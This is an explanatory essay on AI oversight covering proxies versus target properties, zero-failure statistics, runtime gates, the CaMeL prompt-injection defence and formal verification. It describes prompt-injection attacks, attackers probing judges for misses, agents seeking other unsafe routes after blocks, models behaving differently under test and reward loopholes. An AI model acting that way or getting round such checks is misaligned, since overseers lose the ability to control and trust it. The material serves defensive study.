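# Checkable properties and important properties in AI oversight

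## What it means to check a property, and why important ones are hard to check

Overseeing an AI system means finding out whether it behaves acceptably and stepping in when it does not. Developers do this before and after they release a model, companies do it when they let software act on their behalf, and governments have begun to require it. A program can confirm that an action matches a rule, that a proof contains no invalid step, that code passes its tests, or that a developer used more than a set amount of computing power. No program can confirm in the same way that a system does what its users meant, that it has no hidden aim, or that it could not help somebody cause great harm. Overseers care mostly about this second group of properties, but their evidence consists mostly of rule matches, test results and measurements.

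A *property* is a statement that is true or false of a system or its behaviour, such as "never emails an outsider". A *specification* is a precise written statement of what a system must do. A *verifier* is the program, person or procedure that decides whether a property holds. A property is *checkable* if a fixed procedure can decide it from evidence the overseer has, within the time and resources the overseer can spare. The *target property* is the one the overseer cares about, whether or not anyone can check it, and a *proxy* is a checkable property that the overseer uses in its place. A proxy is a *sufficient condition* if its truth guarantees that the target property holds, but most proxies do not guarantee this.

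### An assistant that sends email

Suppose a charity gives an AI assistant access to its donor records and email account. The charity wants the assistant to disclose no confidential donor information, so it sets a rule that messages may go only to addresses on an approved list. This rule is checkable because a few lines of code can compare each recipient with the list before a message is sent.

The assistant now sends the newsletter's mailing file to the printing firm, which is on the list. The file also lists each donor's gifts and includes a note about one donor's illness, so the message breaches confidentiality even though it obeys the rule. Later a teacher writes to ask when the charity's shop opens. Her address is not on the list, so the rule blocks a reply that would have disclosed nothing confidential. Obeying the rule is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for confidentiality.

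A verifier can err by passing something bad or by failing something good. The address checker makes neither error about addresses, but it makes both once the charity treats it as a verifier of confidentiality. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) describes both errors in an imaginary contract for a refrigerator. The contract specifies an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, along with the power draw, cost and volume. These terms don't rule out a cold plastic bag, yet a good refrigerator violates them when somebody puts a running toaster inside. Designers of AI agents (language models that act through software tools) face the same problem with prompt injection, where an attacker plants text that redirects the agent reading it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who argue that a fixed policy either admits attacks that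 manipulate context or blocks legitimate requests.

The charity could instead look for a sufficient condition. "The assistant sends nothing" is sufficient, but it would make the assistant useless for email. "The assistant sends only texts that staff have written in advance" would keep some of the usefulness, but it is not sufficient, because a standard thank-you for a gift could reach the donor's spouse, who did not know about the gift. Even a condition that looks safe therefore needs an argument that it is sufficient.

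The target is hard to check directly because "discloses confidential information" is a *semantic property*, one that depends on meaning, so deciding it takes a judge that can err. Checking also takes more labor as the number of messages grows. A member of staff can read every message when there are fifty a day. But if the assistant's supplier serves thousands of charities that together send a million messages a day, reading each for one minute would occupy about 2,100 people working eight-hour days.

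Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested something close to the charity's problem. They ran 12 agents on 936 office tasks in simulated email, calendar, document and messaging applications. In one task a recruiter asks for a candidate update, and the agent copies a background-check record into its message to the hiring manager. A list of approved recipients would have let the message through, because the manager was supposed to receive the update. Each agent completed more than 93% of its tasks, but the share of tasks on which it leaked at least one protected item ranged from 32.5% to 94.4% across agents. Those rates are a poor guide to ordinary office work, because the benchmark keeps only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. On average the agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card items and 84.7% of personal preferences. A card number has a recognisable format, so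 a simple filter could also catch it, whereas the confidentiality of a preference depends on who receives it and why.

Task completion is also a poor proxy for privacy. *Capable but Careless* (2026) found that leakage varied by more than 80 percentage points among agents of similar usefulness. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cut privacy failures per step by 53–80% by making agents consider the recipients, and what they could infer, before acting, with some loss of usefulness that varied by model. But measuring leakage requires an answer key. For every task, the language model judge in *AgentCIScope* had a list of protected items and the people who must not receive them, which the charity doesn't have for tomorrow's email.

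### Four gaps

A passed check can mislead for several different reasons, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The *specification gap* is the difference between what people want and what they write down. The charity, for example, wrote a rule about addresses when it cared about contents. Smith's example is a program that must split a number C into A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The program has a valid proof of correctness, because nobody wrote that 1 does not count. If the author then forbids 1, the program may return −1 and −14. More care would fix that omission, but some wishes are hard to state exactly however careful the author is. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things newsletter, 2025) discusses code that pads text to a given width. Programmers have proved that the output has the right length, but it is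 much harder to express in mathematics that people will see the columns line up.

The *modelling gap* is the difference between the specification's model of the system and the system that people deploy. The charity's rule assumes that information leaves only through the send function, but the deployed assistant can also share a document by link. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen. Smith argues that a proof of the program would probably not have exposed the problem, since the program and its specification would have shared the same inadequate model of the world. For AI agents, *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that a software layer around an AI model emits only permitted actions, whatever the model outputs. The proof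 explicitly assumes that every external effect passes through the modelled interface.

The *coverage gap* is the difference between the cases somebody has observed and all the cases that can occur. Ten thousand test emails might pass a check before one fails because it quotes an old thread that mentions a bequest. A mathematical proof can close this gap for every case its specification covers, which is its main advantage over testing, but it leaves the specification and modelling gaps open.

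Last, the *inspection gap* is the difference between what the verifier is allowed to examine and what it would need to examine. The charity's checker reads the address line but is not allowed to open the attachment, so rewording the rule won't help it find a donor's name there. The gap widens when the overseer does not run the system. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, a talk on verification, distinguishes questioning a system you control from verifying one that someone else controls. In the second case, the other party may be trying to show that the system has the required properties, and the verifier has to decide whether to believe them.

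### What a record of zero failures supports

The charity's target is an *absence claim*, a claim that a system lacks something, in this case leaks. Testing supports such a claim only up to a limit, and the limit is easy to compute. Let p be the chance that a message leaks. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

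(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. He credits the rule to the statistician Hanley. Published series of keyhole operations had recorded no vascular injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

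If ten thousand test emails contain no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 3 in 10,000. At a million messages a day, that allows up to about 300 leaks a day.

| Clean independent tests | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks a day still possible at a million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 2,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 |

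The true rate may be zero in every row, but observing no failures does not prove it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically show no failure, and that "zero is not a rate". Very large samples help, where people can afford them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million, based on a million attempts at school mathematics problems with no failures. This bound is higher than the table's figure because it uses a stricter confidence level.

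Testing alone is impractical for ruling out the most serious harms. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate that tests alone would need roughly 115,000 years of operation to show that an airliner meets the standard of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Aircraft makers avoid this by examining how the system works. If engineers have good reason to be 95% confident that a design contains no faults, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more. With testing alone, the same n hours give only even odds of another n. Bloomfield and Rushby regard such understanding as currently infeasible for machine learning, whose internal workings are opaque.

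A test also provides more information if it records how close each case came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each query will draw out a harmful answer, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in a small sample. In tests of misuse that used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution.

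The rule of three makes the same assumption and also assumes that the trials are independent. Either assumption can be false. The first fails if the charity connects a new database, the supplier updates the model, or the December appeal brings in kinds of email that nobody tested. The second fails if a hidden factor affects several outcomes at once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, in which a dangerous task has two steps and an agent succeeds at each with probability r. If the steps are independent, the agent completes both in two attempts with probability r². If one hidden factor decides both, the probability is r. When r is 1 in 100, assuming independence understates the danger a hundredfold.

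Adaptation is worse, because it makes later trials depend on earlier ones. An attacker who learns from each blocked email is not drawing at random from the charity's test set, and if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the clean record is uninformative about real use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that the risk depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. They consider a four-step task with ten failed tests at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record keeps the chance of completing the task below 1 in 100 for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts. Both figures depend on success rates being no higher in deployment than in testing, which testing alone does not establish.

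### What happens when a check becomes a target

People also train systems to pass checks, and reward staff and suppliers for passing them. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. The pressure to pass checks is strong in AI development because developers can most easily train a model on whatever they can score. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists what makes a task easy to train on: agreement about what counts as a good solution, fast checking, checking at scale, a score that ranks solutions, and a close correlation between the check and real quality. The approved-list rule is fast and works at any scale, but it doesn't correlate closely with real quality.

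*Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Three can occur without an adversary. A proxy may correlate imperfectly with the goal, as height does with skill at basketball. The correlation may break down at extreme values. The proxy may also correlate with the goal without causing it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, but a system rewarded for length produces longer answers that are no better. In the fourth mechanism, an adversary deliberately manipulates the proxy. The 2022 paper set this mechanism aside because its models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy, but it warned that its results might break down once models were.

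At the charity, careless drift might begin with a manager who treats every blocked email as a fault. Staff add an address whenever the assistant stalls, and after a year the list has 4,000 entries, yet checks still find no violations of the rule. An occasional review of randomly chosen messages would probably reveal the problem. In a case of deliberate exploitation, a marketing firm that wants donors' names might register as a supplier, get onto the list and ask the assistant for the usual mailing file. Random review is a weaker defence here, because the firm can make its request rarely and word it to look routine.

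Training can find a loophole that nobody planned, without any representation of the overseer or the rule's purpose, and then exploit it as consistently as a determined cheat would. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning (training by reward), warns that scores for search quality, cost and steps completed on a website can all be verified mechanically but still exploited. It rates the risk as low for mathematics with a known answer, where passing the check is nearly the same as achieving the goal.

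We favoured varied cases with a public record of both the check and its purpose, so the cases below are better evidence of how the gap arises than of how common it is.

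## Rules enforced on an AI agent's actions

The charity's address check is a simple *gate*, a runtime monitor (a component that observes a system while it runs) that can block an action before it happens. Gates suit AI agents because agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests that ordinary software carries out. A program can read the tool's name and arguments without interpreting the conversation that led to them.

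In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built gates for an agent that handles customer service tasks, such as cancelling bookings, at a simulated airline.

1. The agent outputs the name of the cancellation tool and the number of the reservation.
2. The surrounding software holds the call and passes it to the gate, which can read the booking database but cannot change it.
3. The gate looks up the fare, the timing, the insurance and any flights already taken, and compares them with the airline's cancellation rule.
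4. If the rule allows the cancellation, the call runs unchanged. If not, the tool never runs, and the agent receives a message with the reason so that it can try something else.

The gate uses no language model, so it always makes the same decision given the same tool call and database. The gate matters here because the airline's own tool checks only that a reservation exists before cancelling it, whatever the policy says about refunds. When a small model, GPT-4o mini, ran the service desk, 78% of its failures left the database in an incorrect state without any error message.

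Four gates that block forbidden actions raised the share of tasks a small model completed from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. Blocking helped because the forbidden cancellation would often have spoiled the task. Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which was right all 161 times it fired. Another of the four gates was right only 5% of the time, which shows that a deterministic gate can consistently apply a bad rule. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, went from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, but nobody repeated that run, and the margin of error on its gain nearly reaches zero.

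### What a gate can enforce

A gate must decide from what has happened so far. Schneider studied mechanisms with this restriction in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). They watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a policy, but they have no information about what the program would do later or might have done instead. He proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*.

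The term is technical, and narrower than "safe" in ordinary speech. A safety property forbids some kind of event, and every violation becomes visible at a definite point. Write σ for a complete run and σ[..i] for its first i steps. A set P of acceptable runs is a safety property if:

for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that no continuation of σ[..i] lies in P.

"Send no message after reading a file" meets this definition. Schneider enforces it with a two-state machine. The machine starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and then blocks every send. If a send got through, nothing the program did afterwards could make the run acceptable.

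"The agent eventually does the task" does not meet the definition. However long the agent has idled, it might still do the task at the next step, so no finite record can establish a violation. Requirements that something good must eventually happen are called *liveness properties*. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A gate can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can comply by doing nothing.

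With a deadline, a requirement to finish a task becomes a safety property. For example, the record at step 100 shows whether the agent did the task within 100 steps. But a gate still cannot make the agent finish. As the deadline approaches, it can only halt the agent, which leaves the task undone. If the deadline is in seconds, halting the agent does not even prevent a violation, because time keeps passing.

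An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every safety property that a gate can enforce, so a record of no violations is not evidence that the agent is useful. Schneider makes the related point that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces any weaker one, and that the strictest policy forbids everything. The charity's "send nothing" rule was such a policy.

The charity also wants confidentiality, meaning that outsiders learn nothing about a donor's illness from the assistant's behaviour. One precise version of this is *noninterference*, the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider observes. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why this is a requirement on a whole set of runs, which it calls a *hyperproperty*, and not on a single run. Suppose one system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same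 whatever the secret is. A second system always outputs the secret bit. If the secret is 1 and the output is 1, a monitor watching that run cannot tell which system produced it. Telling them apart requires knowing what the system could have output had the secret been 0.

In practice, gates described as stopping leaks enforce a substitute rule. The rule "Send no message after reading the secret file" is sufficient to prevent the agent from leaking the file by message, provided that the gate detects every way of reading and every way of sending. It also blocks every harmless message after the file has been read. Schneider notes that all monitors of this type block some harmless actions, because the policy they enforce implies the absence of information flow but is not equivalent to it.

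### When a rule depends on meaning

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to AI agents, whose actions are often irreversible and whose rules often depend on meaning. His running example is an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three policies. Transfers to any one recipient must stay under a daily cap. The assistant must send nothing after the user revokes access. It may email personal information only to people on an approved list.

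The gate can check the first two policies by looking up data. For the cap, it keeps a running total for each recipient and day, using a trusted clock. For revocation, it has to store a record of one event. For the email policy, a program can check the recipient against the list, but whether the text "contains personal information" is a semantic property, so the gate also needs a *judge*, usually another language model, to read and score the message.

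Ray proves that if the gate receives correct answers to the questions its rules depend on, it can enforce exactly those safety properties whose acceptable histories it can recognise with its memory. The records contain the correct answers for caps and revocation, but for personal information the answers come from a judge, and the theorem guarantees only that the gate will act faithfully on whatever the judge reports.

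The developer can still get a weaker, statistical guarantee by collecting known violations and setting the judge's threshold so that it catches nearly all of them. If an episode has H steps and the developer tolerates a probability δ of an unsafe episode, the judge may miss at most a fraction δ/H of violations at each step. For 20 steps and a 5% risk, that is one violation in 400. The guarantee assumes that the sampled violations resemble those in deployment and that nobody is manipulating the judge's input. It also doesn't limit how many harmless actions the gate blocks, so a gate could meet it by blocking every action.

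Ray tested 23 judges on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary office, banking and travel tasks with planted malicious instructions. When the target was to miss at most 5% of violations, calibration set every judge to block everything. The small sample is enough to explain that result, because each calibration used only half of the 35 violations and the method needs at least 19 to certify 5% with any other threshold. With a 10% target, the model Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. Ray also ran an agent live with a smaller judge. Successful attacks fell from 45 in 949 episodes to 4, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

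Rarity makes false alarms worse. Suppose the charity's supplier installs a much better judge, which detects 95% of bad messages and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Suppose also that one message in 10,000 is bad. On a day with a million messages the judge produces these results:

| | Bad messages | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
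| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are true, or about 1 in 100. If the gate blocks every message the judge flags, it stops about 105 harmless messages for each leak. If staff read the flagged messages instead, at a minute each, the work takes about 21 people on eight-hour days, compared with 2,100 to read every message. So the judge is quite useful for choosing what people should read, but rather poor at deciding alone what to block. A higher detection rate would barely change this, since perfect detection would add only five true alarms. For half the alarms to be true, the judge would have to flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless messages.

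When an agent is under attack, bad actions are no longer rare, and the main worry becomes the ones the judge misses. If an attacker makes 20 attempts and the judge independently misses each with probability 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, rejects filters built on language models. He argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because an attacker will keep looking for the remaining 1%.

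### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what data from untrusted sources can influence. It does this without classifying text as malicious or benign.

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of an email as a single stream of text, and no known method makes it reliably follow instructions in one part and ignore them in another. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and plans the tool calls, but never reads emails or web pages. A *quarantined* model reads those, but has no tools and can only return values, such as a name or an address.

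Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address. A malicious sentence in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads the email.

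This division of work still has a weakness, which the CaMeL paper pointed out in Willison's original proposal. The email can influence which address the quarantined model returns. The plan would then run exactly as written but send the message, along with any confidential document it carried, to the attacker.

CaMeL therefore attaches tags, called *capabilities*, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these tags as recording a value's sources and who may read it. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and passes the tags along, so an address extracted from an untrusted email also counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. In Bob's case, the policy might allow the message if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise require the user's approval. The interpreter can check from its own records whether the address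 came from an untrusted source, while deciding whether the email is an attack would need a judge.

CaMeL performs very well when measured by how few attacks succeed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended AgentDojo to multi-agent systems and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran it.

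CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, but the size of the loss varies widely. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that CaMeL's main published configuration completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for the same system without the defence. Across six model configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. In the *SecureClaw* rerun, which adapted the released code, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own rival system completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed about half as many banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. These checks, which stop data from going to the wrong place, can therefore account for much of the loss.

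CaMeL also uses more computation. Its designers report that a median task takes 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it does without the defence. When an agent operates a computer through its screen, the privileged model has to plan for situations it cannot see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL for such agents, in which long plans covering many possible screens made up most of the cost. Adding a check on the consistency of what the agent sees raised the cost of 17 tasks from $5.40 to $11.57.

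CaMeL also creates work for users. Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges that people who face constant requests for approval may start agreeing to everything. The interpreter would still enforce the rule that the user must approve an action, but approval would no longer be much evidence that the user had considered it.

CaMeL does not protect against manipulation that affects only text. Suppose the user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, and a planted review persuades the quarantined model to recommend a bad hotel. The assistant makes the same tool calls as it would have without the planted review and sends no data to the wrong place, so the interpreter blocks nothing. Yu and colleagues found the same limit with a different gate. One attack that still succeeded on the travel tasks targeted only what the agent told the user, so there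 was no tool call to check. CaMeL can establish that untrusted text did not choose the agent's actions, but not that the user received an honest answer.

Several groups have since tried to extend the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it does not automatically carry over to a system of several agents, because text that one agent handles as data can reach another as an instruction. Each agent's guarantee depends on its instructions coming from a trustworthy source, which another agent may not be. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. Agents completed fewer tasks as a result, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

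CaMeL has no proof that its tracking catches every flow of information, and Garby and colleagues identify cases that it misses. They designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They then proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language and checked the proof by computer. This avoids the limit on monitors because the proof covers every run a program could have, not just the one in progress. An agent written in the language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off.

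When a plan exists as a program, it can also be checked for properties that a gate cannot check by examining one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues convert CaMeL's plan into a finite model and examine every path through it before any tool runs. They can check a liveness property, such as "every ticket that the agent opens is eventually closed", and return a failing plan to the language model for repair. The method allows for any number of passes through a loop, so it rejects some plans that would have been fine. It can confirm that the plan closes the ticket, but not that anybody solved the problem the ticket described.

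### Turning written policies into gates

All of these systems need rules, and most organisations have theirs in prose. To see how much of that prose a machine could enforce, *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,361 policies from the coding-agent instruction files of 64 popular software projects. It then sorted the policies by what a check would require. Language models did most of the sorting, and people reviewed a sample.

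| What a check requires | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| Inspecting the contents of files | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables to another |
| Matching a single event | 29% | Never push code directly to the main branch |
| Remembering several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

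By this count, a machine could observe whether 83% of the policies were kept or broken, but that figure overstates how checkable the rules are as written. Only about a quarter of those policies named the commands and files involved. For the rest, somebody must first work out what "the full test suite" means in the project, or whether the user has given permission for the task. A gate on tool calls also cannot detect what a script does after it starts, so Zheng and colleagues enforce their rules inside the operating system, where the script's effects are visible.

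Yu and colleagues studied what goes wrong when a language model translates a written policy into rules for a gate. In their system, NOMOS, a model proposes rules for each clause. A conventional program then checks each rule against the list of available tools and the arguments they accept, and repairs or rejects any that cannot work. In a retail policy, one clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. But the agent could authenticate customers only by using two of the blocked tools, which look customers up, so it could never have used any tool. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting the two lookup tools.

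Such defects were common. The program repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer. All the proposals named real tools, and the defective ones would have run but behaved incorrectly.

Other mistakes produce a rule that runs without error but misstates the policy. A telephone company's policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the company wants to send them. Checking the rule against the list of tools could not have exposed the error. Yu and colleagues found it by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

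With the repaired rules, the share of the airline agent's database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. For the retailer's agent, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353, but it did not complete fewer tasks.

The banking tests show the specification gap more clearly. The gate allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or had paid before. Across 288 attacked runs, it stopped every payment to the attacker's account. In eight of those runs, however, the agent sent the money to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allowed but the user had not requested. The rule also blocked a bill payment the user had requested, because the account number appeared only on the bill. These are the same two errors as in the charity example. In the messaging tasks, one repair reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it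 also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a worse outcome. In one study, gates blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the "verifier tax" and cautions that it rests on that single study. The difference from the airline gates, which raised task success, seems to depend on what happens after a refusal. An agent that has made an isolated mistake can often recover when a gate tells it why the call failed, but an agent that has no acceptable way to finish, or does not recognise one, will use the refusal as a hint about what to try next. The number of blocked actions does not distinguish these cases, so the share of tasks completed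 both correctly and within the rules is a more informative measure.

### A proof that covers every action

A gate is a program and may contain bugs. Moon and Varshney designed the proof in *Containment Verification* to rule out any bug that would let a forbidden action past the software layer around the model. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks proofs about its programs. They represent the AI as an empty procedure that may return any action of the permitted type, and the verifier has to show that the layer stays within the policy for every such action. The proof does not depend on how the model behaves, so it still holds if the model is replaced with a more capable or more deceptive one.

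They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The proved policy limits the agent to reading files inside its workspace, calling tools on a list, and taking at most a fixed number of steps. These limits are all safety properties in Schneider's sense. The proof closes the coverage gap within the modelled interface.

Such a proof is more useful when the permitted actions are narrow. If one of them is "run any command on this computer", the proof establishes only that the agent ran a command. The proof can also succeed when the policy omits something its writers cared about, or even when the policy is vacuous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for the same general approach, in which developers treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce their rules outside it. It also acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy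 captures what people intended, and lists this as an open research problem.

Moon and Varshney's method covers conditions on actions, arguments and the state of the system. It deliberately ignores what the model's words mean, so it excludes truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation. The charity could use it to guarantee that the assistant writes only to approved addresses, for any message from any model. That guarantee would still hold if the assistant falsely told a donor that her gift had paid for a well.

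## Machine-checked proofs about software

Moon and Varshney wrote their containment proof in Dafny, which, like Lean and Rocq, is a tool for checking mathematical proofs by computer. *Formal verification* means using such a tool to prove that a program meets a specification in every case the specification covers. For decades this took too much work for most software. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* that verifying the authorization engine of Amazon's cloud service took four expert person-years. Language models can now write proofs millions of lines long, so deciding what to prove has become much of the difficulty.

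### How a proof checker works

A program copies a message into a block of memory with 64 places, numbered 0 to 63. Writing to place 64 would overwrite whatever is stored next to the block. Attackers use such errors, called *buffer overflows*, to take control of programs. A counter i starts at 0. While some of the message remains and i < 64, the program copies one byte to place i and adds 1 to i.

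To prove that the program never writes outside the block, somebody first proposes an *invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here it is 0 ≤ i ≤ 64. The proof then has three steps:

1. At the start i is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If the invariant holds and the loop continues, then i < 64, so the write lands somewhere from 0 to 63. Adding 1 makes i at most 64, so the invariant still holds.
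3. By induction, the invariant holds on every pass, and no write lands outside the block.

The checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by a permitted rule. These steps cover messages of every length, which no amount of testing could do. If the programmer had written i ≤ 64 by mistake, step 2 would fail, because i could be 64 when the program writes. The program would then have no valid proof of safety, and the failed step would point to the bug.

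Finding an invariant can take ingenuity, but checking the steps is mechanical, so an AI that proposes a bad invariant only wastes some time. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best applications of language models because when a model hallucinates, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, counts proofs as the one component that needs no outside review. The idea is older than language models. Keles notes that proof engineers have long used search programs that may produce nonsense, because a sound checker examines their output.

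### What people still have to trust

The *trusted base* is the set of parts that must be right for a guarantee to hold, including the checker. Kleppmann describes the checker as a small, verified piece of code that an invalid proof has almost no chance of getting past. But a model that tries millions of times to get proofs accepted might find a flaw that no human user would have triggered. Keles reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate them.

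A proof can also depend on assumptions that nobody has proved. Dafny lets a programmer declare a statement to be an axiom, or switch off verification for a piece of code. Both leave markers in the source code that a text search finds easily. The specification is much harder to check, and so is the model of the language or processor that defines what each instruction does. If that model is wrong about an instruction, the checker can accept a valid proof that does not hold when the program runs on a real machine.

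Experience with verified software suggests that the remaining bugs are in these trusted parts. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that run across several computers and whose developers had proved them correct. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Most arose where proved code relied on a false assumption about code outside the proof, so more proof work on the protocols would not have found them.

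### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published the results of a project to verify existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

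The project started from *fuzz tests*, so nobody had to write a new specification for each library. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing a library requires a short program, called the entry point, that takes a block of bytes and passes it to the library's functions. The 123 libraries already had entry points because they belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

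A fuzz run establishes that the program survived the inputs it received. The project replaced those inputs with all inputs up to a size limit:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program, run on x in the modelled environment, exits normally.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally rules out a crash, a memory-safety error (such as the buffer overflow above) and a failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code). Claude proved the property for 239 entry points, about two per library. The number of inputs smaller than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a negligible fraction of them.

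The conversion from fuzz test to theorem was automatic, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. Claude therefore had to prove statements it had not chosen. It wrote about 180 million lines for the Rocq checker. A binary (a compiled program) with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. That is too much text for people to review, but they don't have to, because Rocq would reject a proof that contained a mistake.

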